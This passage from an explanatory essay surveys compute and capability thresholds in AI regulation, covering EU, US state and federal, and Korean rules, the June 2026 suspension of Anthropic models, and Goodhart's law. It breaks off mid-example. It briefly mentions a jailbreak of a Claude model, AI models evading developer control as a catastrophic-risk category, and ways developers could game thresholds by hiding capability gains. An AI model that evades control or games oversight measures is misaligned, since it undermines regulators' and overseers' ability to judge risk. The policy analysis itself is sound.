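# Capability thresholds in AI regulation and how they can be gamed

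## What a threshold is and how AI models are trained and tested

In AI regulation, a capability threshold is a measured level at which a legal duty, a ban or a date begins to apply to an AI model. The European Union has one in force, and legislators and AI companies in the United States have proposed others. The aim is to put the strictest rules on the models that could do the most harm. Nobody can measure that harm directly, so the rules use a substitute, most often training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

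The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose one company trains a general-purpose language model with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations and a rival trains one with 1.1 × 10²⁵, about 22 per cent more. A customer might not be able to tell the two models apart. Both companies must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The rival must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, and explain how it estimated the figure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. It must then assess and reduce the model's risks throughout the model's life, maintain robust cybersecurity, and track and report serious incidents.

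### Thresholds, targets and proxies

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule. A quantity is compared with a fixed value, and whoever exceeds that value comes under more scrutiny. Other fields have long used such rules. US law limits lead in accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million and puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer Federal Reserve supervision.

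Under the lead rule, a laboratory measures the poison itself. The bank rule uses the size of the balance sheet as a substitute for the damage a collapse would do to the economy, which nobody measures. The damage is the target, meaning what the regulator cares about, and the balance sheet is the proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. AI rules resemble the bank rule. The target is usually the harm a model could do, and the proxy is something a developer or an inspector can count.

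A proxy can diverge from its target through mis-specification or gaming. Mis-specification is a mismatch that exists even if nobody tries to exploit it. Gaming is changing the measured value, or the thing measured, to alter one's legal position without a matching change in the target. If the rival company trains a smaller, weaker model to stay under 10²⁵, it escapes the extra duties but has not gamed the threshold, because the public also gets a less powerful model. It has gamed the threshold if it stays under the line and recovers the missing ability in a way the rule does not count.

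The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. The EU's threshold triggers duties, mainly to test, protect and report, while other proposals would trigger a prohibition. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a conditional prohibition, in which developers would commit not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

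Crossing a threshold may also start a waiting period or a deadline. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said that it will voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. Its chief executive wants a similar requirement in law, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits on AI that improves itself among five principles for legislation. Deadlines can also apply to old models, for instance through a timetable for withdrawing them.

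### How developers train a model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers through an automated process called training, which has two main stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The training program shows the model a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Predicting the next line of a proof or a computer program is much easier for a model that has picked up how proofs and programs work, so training a model to predict text also produces abilities that nobody specifically trained for.

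Developers track progress at this stage with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is one half, and higher as p falls further. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over all the held-out tokens, and a lower average means better predictions.

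After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but rather poor at doing what people ask, so developers train it further in a second stage. They may fine-tune it, which means training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and a checking program, another model or a person scores the attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn this way to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things.

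How much the second stage adds depends partly on how one describes it. OpenAI describes the later techniques as drawing out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, while Kaplan describes RL as teaching. Either way, the effect can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from RL.

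### What happens when a model runs

After training, people use the model, a stage engineers call inference. The model takes in a prompt, produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. The parameters normally stay fixed during inference. Each token takes some computation, so a long answer takes more than a short one.

A reasoning model uses extra computation at run time to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This lets it solve problems that it would fail if it had to answer at once. OpenAI calls the resulting increase in capabilities drastic. Developers can also connect a model to a web browser or a computer's command line and let it work through a long task as an agent. What a model can do therefore depends on its training and on how much computation and which tools its user gives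 it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, finds that every compute-based regime in its survey bases its threshold on training compute, and that none imposes obligations for running the model.

### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a standard test whose scores people can compare across models and over time. One of the best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on which random guessing earns 25 per cent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the older GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, and GPT-3, the best language model when the test appeared in 2020, scored 43.9. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 in 2025. Scores can hardly rise above 93, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors.

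MMLU measures general knowledge, while other benchmarks test knowledge related to particular dangers. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, mentions WMDP, which tests knowledge that someone might want in order to do harm with biology, chemistry or computer security. The report also describes how developers use such tests to judge risk. The least demanding approach compares a new model with an earlier one that the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, for example, it probably adds no biological risk. A more demanding approach looks for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think amateurs lack and would need to make a weapon, such as competent laboratory work, and tests whether the model supplies it. The most elaborate approach is a simulation in which novices attempt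 a stand-in for the dangerous procedure, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer measures how much the model raises their success rate.

Developers already use such results in their own rules. Several have published safety frameworks that name capabilities in advance, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. A model that reaches one of these capabilities triggers further safeguards or a further risk assessment.

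### Why regulators use a proxy

A law might count arithmetic operations rather than rely on test results for danger mainly because the two first become available at very different times. Bommasani and colleagues call the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time".

| What a rule could measure | Example for AI | When the developer can know it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | At any time |
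| The cost of training | Training compute | As an estimate, before training starts |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After development |
| The effect on the world | Number of commercial users | After release |

If a rule requires developers to act early in a model's development, its threshold must use a quantity they know by then. A company that learns only after release that a rule covers its model can hardly change how it governed the training data. Early notice also gives the company time to prepare. Training compute suits this purpose because developers have to budget for it anyway, and the data centre's operator may be able to check the figure.

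A model's abilities can appear late and without warning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year before a stronger one began to produce a series of groundbreaking results. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that such abilities would emerge then. He adds that "we may not be testing" today for the abilities that come next. A threshold on test scores can cover only the dangers that someone has written a test for.

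*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends using compute as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for the risk of a catastrophic failure, which is inherently difficult to assess. Compute can be counted, and every frontier model needs it.

### The two errors a line can make

Any threshold based on a proxy will misclassify some models. It may catch a harmless model (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative).

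Raising a threshold usually means regulating fewer harmless models but missing more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Consider a hypothetical population of 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A low threshold covers 20 models, 8 of them dangerous, so it includes 12 harmless models unnecessarily and misses 2 dangerous ones. A higher threshold covers 10 models, 6 of them dangerous, so it includes only 4 harmless models but misses 4 dangerous ones. A proxy that tracked danger more closely would reduce both errors.

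A threshold can cover harmless work or miss work it should cover, and which error is worse depends on the harm each does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses the first error, and lists as a main advantage of a compute threshold that it spares low-risk training runs below it the regulatory burden. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, worry more about the second. They are classifying uses of computing power, not models, for a rule meant to slow AI progress, and they would much rather count some harmless work as progress than let real progress pass as something else. That seems sensible for such a rule, because any progress it misses speeds up what it is meant to slow. The same preference would be harder to defend in a rule that covered thousands of small developers.

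Any real example of a dangerous model that a threshold missed is open to dispute, because the danger is uncertain. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes one example, a biology model that works with proteins. ESM3's developers trained it with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, so the law does not automatically presume that it poses a systemic risk. The paper argues that it does pose one, and that the Commission should use its power to designate models below the threshold. The law also allows for the opposite error, by letting a company whose model is above the threshold try to rebut the presumption.

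### Absolute, relative and rate thresholds

Thresholds also differ in what they compare a model with. An absolute threshold is a fixed number, a relative threshold depends on the distance from the best model at the time, and a rate threshold depends on how fast models are improving.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a company's model scores 148 on a capability index, a single number that combines many test scores. The best model on the market scores 151, and the company's own best model a year ago scored 135.

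- Absolute: a law covers every model that scores 150 or more. The model falls outside it.
- Relative: a law covers every model within 5 points of the leader. The model is 3 points behind, so the law applies.
- Rate: a law covers every company whose best score has risen by more than 10 points in a year. The rise is 13 points, and the law applies here too.

Suppose that a year later a competitor releases a model that scores 165. The first model has not changed, but it is now 17 points behind the leader, so the relative rule no longer covers it. The absolute rule still does not cover it, but will cover more and more models as the field advances unless someone raises the threshold.

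A law can combine relative and absolute thresholds. The EU's test is relative in substance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act also sets an absolute figure of 10²⁵, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model above this figure meets the relative test.

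Measuring a rate requires at least two measurements and an agreed starting point. The nearest thing to a working example of a rate threshold is in Anthropic's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI development. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and plausibly between about 1.3 and 3 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz reports these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that, in the view of METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, the company appears to have already crossed its threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic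 redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

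## What the laws and bills measure, and what follows from it

METR compared Anthropic's progress with a threshold that Anthropic wrote for itself. Legislators have mostly chosen measures that are easier to count. The main laws for the most powerful models start with a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California, New York and South Korea. Several American laws and bills also test the developer's revenue or spending, so two companies with identical models can have different duties. The rules also differ in who may change the threshold and whether they may raise or lower it.

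### The European Union's AI Act

Providers of general-purpose models have extra duties if their model is classified as one "with systemic risk" under Article 51 of the AI Act. A model is in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

That definition changes as the best models improve, but the presumption stays at 10²⁵ operations, so a model can meet one and not the other. Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, when that put it close to the best available. By the end of 2026 the model is far behind and no longer meets the definition, but the law still presumes that it does. If another developer matches the best models of 2026 with only 8 × 10²⁴ operations, its model meets the definition but the presumption doesn't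 apply.

When it notifies the Commission, the first developer may submit substantiated arguments under Article 52 that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission may reject them. The second developer's position is less clear. As worded, the duty to notify depends on the model's capabilities, so staying under 10²⁵ does not fully excuse the company from notifying. But no official score marks the point at which a model matches the most advanced ones, so in practice the duty depends mostly on the compute figure.

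The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
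- benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The annex assigns no weights to its criteria and, apart from the user figure, sets no thresholds for them. This lets the Commission designate a small model with alarming test results, but a developer cannot predict whether its model will be designated. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

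The Commission may raise or lower the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as grounds for a change. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the level in force.

This classification does not depend on the size of the company. A start-up and a trillion-dollar company both fall under the presumption if each trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

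### The laws that start at 10²⁶

The higher American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The Commerce Department could revise both figures. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank, finds that American bills often took their high compute thresholds from Biden's order and added a test of compute cost or revenue. The main laws and bills that followed did not include the separate threshold for biology.

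California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers foundation models, which the codified text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. If such a model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, its developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer must also publish and follow a safety framework. Only the legislature can change these thresholds, but a state department will recommend updates every year from 2027.

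New York's RAISE Act ended up close to this. The version the legislature first passed set a $100 million threshold for a developer's spending on compute. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has also enacted safeguards, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

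South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, so the government can change it without going back to parliament. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. Operators of systems above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life.

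Revenue tests spare small firms paperwork, but a company's sales are a poor guide to what its model can do. Under SB 53, a laboratory that raises several billion dollars from investors, trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and sells nothing has only the lighter duties and does not have to publish a safety framework. A company with revenue above the threshold must meet all the duties, even if its model is weaker and was trained with just over 10²⁶ operations.

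These laws also give legal force to thresholds that the developers choose. SB 53 requires the companies it covers to write a framework describing how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and then to comply with it. Because each company decides which test result counts as dangerous, a company that sets a lenient threshold has less to comply with.

### The FRONTIER Act

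Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill keeps the 10²⁶ compute threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It then sorts developers into three tiers by money, measured over the preceding 36 months.

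| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

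All three tiers require a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company must pass both the revenue and spending tests to move up. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, estimates that roughly five companies fall in the top tier. Its author had complained that an earlier draft looked only at revenue, which would have let a rich laboratory with no sales train frontier models without any obligations, and welcomes the new tiers as a fix. The fix is partial, because such a laboratory must now meet transparency and incident-reporting requirements but stays in the lowest tier until its revenue passes $50 million over three years, whatever it spends.

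The 36-month window makes the tiers harder to game than an annual test would. Under a calendar-year test, a company near the line could push a large contract from December into January. Under the House bill, revenue counts for three years, and the company must check its position on the first day of every month. The bill also combines affiliates' figures, so moving the model into a subsidiary would not help.

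A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years. The ban on lowering them is hard to reconcile with the same subsection's requirement that the Under Secretary set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, considering advances in algorithms and hardware. If those advances let someone train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, meeting that requirement would mean lowering the compute threshold, which only Congress could do. The power to raise it would still be useful if compute became cheap and many harmless models began to cross 10²⁶ operations.

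A separate Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above it would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. The department would need Congress's approval to change the threshold.

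According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Compute alone would not trigger this power. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the developer could seek a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

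The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several things, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. This definition sets a threshold for the harm but not for its probability. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 100,000 deaths has an expected toll of 100, which is higher than that of a model nearly certain to injure 60 people. The bill leaves the Secretary, and afterwards the courts, to decide whether either risk is material and imminent.

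### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's. A laboratory with no sales would fall under these rules if its budget were large enough, whereas it would owe only the lightest duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The framework also suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities if dangerous models come to need less compute to train. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

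The company then turned these ideas into a draft bill, called AEGIS, and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published it on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An outside evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

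A test score alone would not be enough to block a model. Even if an evaluator showed that a model could take over industrial control systems, the Commerce Department would still have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a disaster was foreseeable and near. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed came close to causing $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Past incidents are weak evidence about a new model, but judges are used to that kind of evidence.

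CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The harm figures in the two are nearly the same, and much of the difference is in who decides. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order and defend it afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to go to court first.

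The draft is also narrower than the framework it came from. The framework's options included a ban on releasing further models until a developer had completed its required evaluations. An agency could impose that ban without predicting a disaster. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, later said the aim was to let Commerce ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. His statement appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, which rejects the draft's terms. Cimino's description is closer to a capability threshold than the draft's reported wording is, because an evaluator can test capabilities and safeguards directly.

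### A classified threshold and the suspension of June 2026

In an executive order on 2 June 2026, President Trump told three agencies to develop, within 60 days, a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting others. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing.

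This is the only American regime in which a score on a test of dangerous ability determines whether a model is covered. A secret test is harder to train for than a public one, but it also leaves developers unable to plan for it. By August the administration had agreed on a framework with the leading companies and declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, and that neither phrase was clearly defined, according to a person familiar with the briefing. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to fall outside it. If so, a company could remove a model from review by publishing its parameters, which would leave the model just as capable and much harder to recall.

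On 12 June, ten days after the June order and long before the agencies' deadline, the government acted without any of this. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the letter's arrival time as 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

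Public accounts of the trigger differ slightly. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known software flaws. It found that other public models could discover the same flaws without a jailbreak.

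The letter does name a general risk. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, describes a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reports in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if the letter named the danger in the terms of the export rules and left out the facts behind it.

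Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, gave the fullest official explanation at a House hearing in July. As S&P Global (2026) reported, a member of Congress asked him about a newspaper story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm or deny the story. He said the action rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, does such assessments. Other departments had not reviewed the decision, and in his view the rules did not require them to.

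None of these documents and statements mentions a compute level, a benchmark score or any other published threshold. The department very probably did not apply a published threshold, though it may have used an internal one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Neither contains a number for AI models. The law firm treats a published control as something the department could still issue, and such a control would show developers what level concerns the government.

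The Commerce Department also lifted the controls by letter. In a second letter, on 26 June, it allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in the company's engagement with the government (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). In a third, on 30 June, it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 on 1 July. According to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the department relied on the company's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future releases. It kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic did not have to bring any measured quantity below a threshold, so other developers cannot learn from the case what would keep their own models on sale.

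Anthropic's draft bill seems to be partly a response to this episode. It would bar every federal agency and officer outside the Commerce Department from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, and would require Commerce to go to a judge. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision probably would not have stopped the June letter, which was based on a different ground, diversion to foreign intelligence services.

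The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, does not set the missing level. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Accounts of the accord mention no compute figure or test score. It applies only to its signatories, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable even against them.

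### Levels in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements also use compute, usually as a ceiling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, suggested a ceiling of 10²⁷ and a limit on how fast a system may compute when it runs.

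The two ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000. The institute wants a ceiling well below present systems because better algorithms could later make the same amount of compute more dangerous. Aguirre's ceiling would allow models beyond those of 2025. Much of the gap reflects a disagreement about how much danger to accept, which better measurement would not settle.

### One model under every regime

Suppose a company with 40 employees trains a general-purpose model using 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The company earns $30 million a year and spends $200 million a year on AI. Testers find that the model discovers and exploits unknown software flaws about as well as the best models on the market. The company keeps the parameters private and sells access in Europe, the United States and South Korea.

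| Regime | Level that matters here | Who may change it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Extra duties apply |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | State legislatures | Not covered |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ and further conditions | Government, by decree | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ | Under Secretary, upwards only | Not covered |
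| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | 10²⁵, and $500 million revenue or $1 billion spending | Not settled; an agency reviews it yearly | Not covered |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Classified cyber test | The agencies that run the test | Perhaps covered, but voluntary |
| Export-control letter | None published | Commerce Department | Possible at any time |
| Institute's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Parties to the treaty | Prohibited |
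| Aguirre's ceiling | 10²⁷ | Not settled | Permitted |

In Europe the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties, despite its size. It could try to rebut the presumption, but the Commission would first ask about its cyber test results. If the company had reached the same ability with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the presumption would not apply, and the Commission would probably have to designate the model under Annex XIII.

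In the United States, the model's cyber ability makes no difference under the state laws or the House bill, because the model is below the compute threshold. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act covers only frontier models, so the Secretary of Commerce could not use it here even with proof that an attack was imminent. If the company then used slightly more than 4 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning to make the model better at writing marketing copy, the total would pass 10²⁶. The company would have to produce transparency and incident reports, and the emergency power would apply, even though the model would be no better at breaking into computers.

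Anthropic's framework leaves the company out for a different reason. The model is six times over the compute threshold, but the company is too small on both financial tests. If a corporation with $600 million in AI revenue bought the company, the same model would probably come under the rules.

The NSA's classified test is the only American measure in the table that covers what makes this model dangerous. The company could decline the review, but Kessler told the House that developers who stay away should know the department has other tools to limit the spread of their models. Using those tools against this company would mean sending it a letter like the one Anthropic received, and with 40 employees, the company would probably also have to switch the model off for everyone.

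## How a measure comes apart from what it stands for

The company with 40 employees falls outside the American laws without trying to, although its model is good at breaking into computers. This is mis-specification, because the compute figure would be a poor guide to the model's ability even if the company had never heard of the threshold. The company would have gamed the threshold if it had planned a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁵ on its lawyers' advice, and recovered the lost ability in some way that isn't counted under the law.

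Mis-specification and gaming look alike from the outside but need different remedies. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes finding a metric closer to the real goal from stopping people who exploit the remaining gap. A regulator can reduce mis-specification by studying more models and choosing a better proxy, but if developers are gaming the measure, a new proxy may only give them something new to work around.

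### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Strathern later paraphrased this in the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By "target" she means a number people try to hit, not the harm a regulator cares about. The social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea before Goodhart.

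*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal G, can observe only a metric M, and sorts cases by whether M passes a threshold c. The paper distinguishes four ways the relationship between M and G can break down.

In the regressional variant, M is G plus random error, so selecting for a high M also selects for a large error. Suppose that danger across all models is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the test adds normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. Half of the variance in scores is then error, so a model that scores 70 has an expected danger of only 60. The $250 billion rule for banks has this problem because it covers not only banks whose collapse would spread, but also some that are big only because they hold many safe assets.

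*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the variant that seems easiest to beat, because a regulator who knows the size of the error can correct for it with Bayes' rule. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both descriptions fit the example, because the regulator can learn that models scoring 70 are really at 60 on average, but still cannot tell which of them are at 50 and which are at 70.

The extremal variant appears when M reaches values outside the range in which people studied it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they can withstand, so the relationship between measured speed and storm damage changes at the top of the scale. A law with a threshold of 92 per cent on the MMLU benchmark, where scores can hardly rise above 93, would have the same problem, because a model slightly better than GPT-4.1 and one vastly better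 could both score 92.5. This problem is harder to foresee than random error, since the relationship may look reliable until it fails.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and what it stands for. For example, AI companies with published safety frameworks might have fewer accidents because careful companies tend to write such documents. If a legislature notices this pattern and requires every company to publish a framework, careless companies will have them too, and having one will no longer indicate that a company is careful. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. The law may still do some good if writing a framework makes a company more careful, but the accident figures don't establish that it does.

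The adversarial variant requires other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, perhaps a legend, in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. The best-known regulatory example is Volkswagen's software, which detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its emissions during the test.

Random error and extreme values cause mis-specification even when no one manipulates the measure. Gaming is adversarial behaviour, and it often works by widening an existing gap between the measure and the capability it stands for. For example, a developer who learns that a test stops distinguishing between models that score above 92 can hide improvements in that range.

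### What a firm gains by staying under a line

Whether a firm responds to a threshold depends on how much the response costs. Suppose a firm earns $10 million for each point its model scores on a capability index, and a law imposes a fixed compliance cost of $40 million on any model that scores above a threshold of 150.

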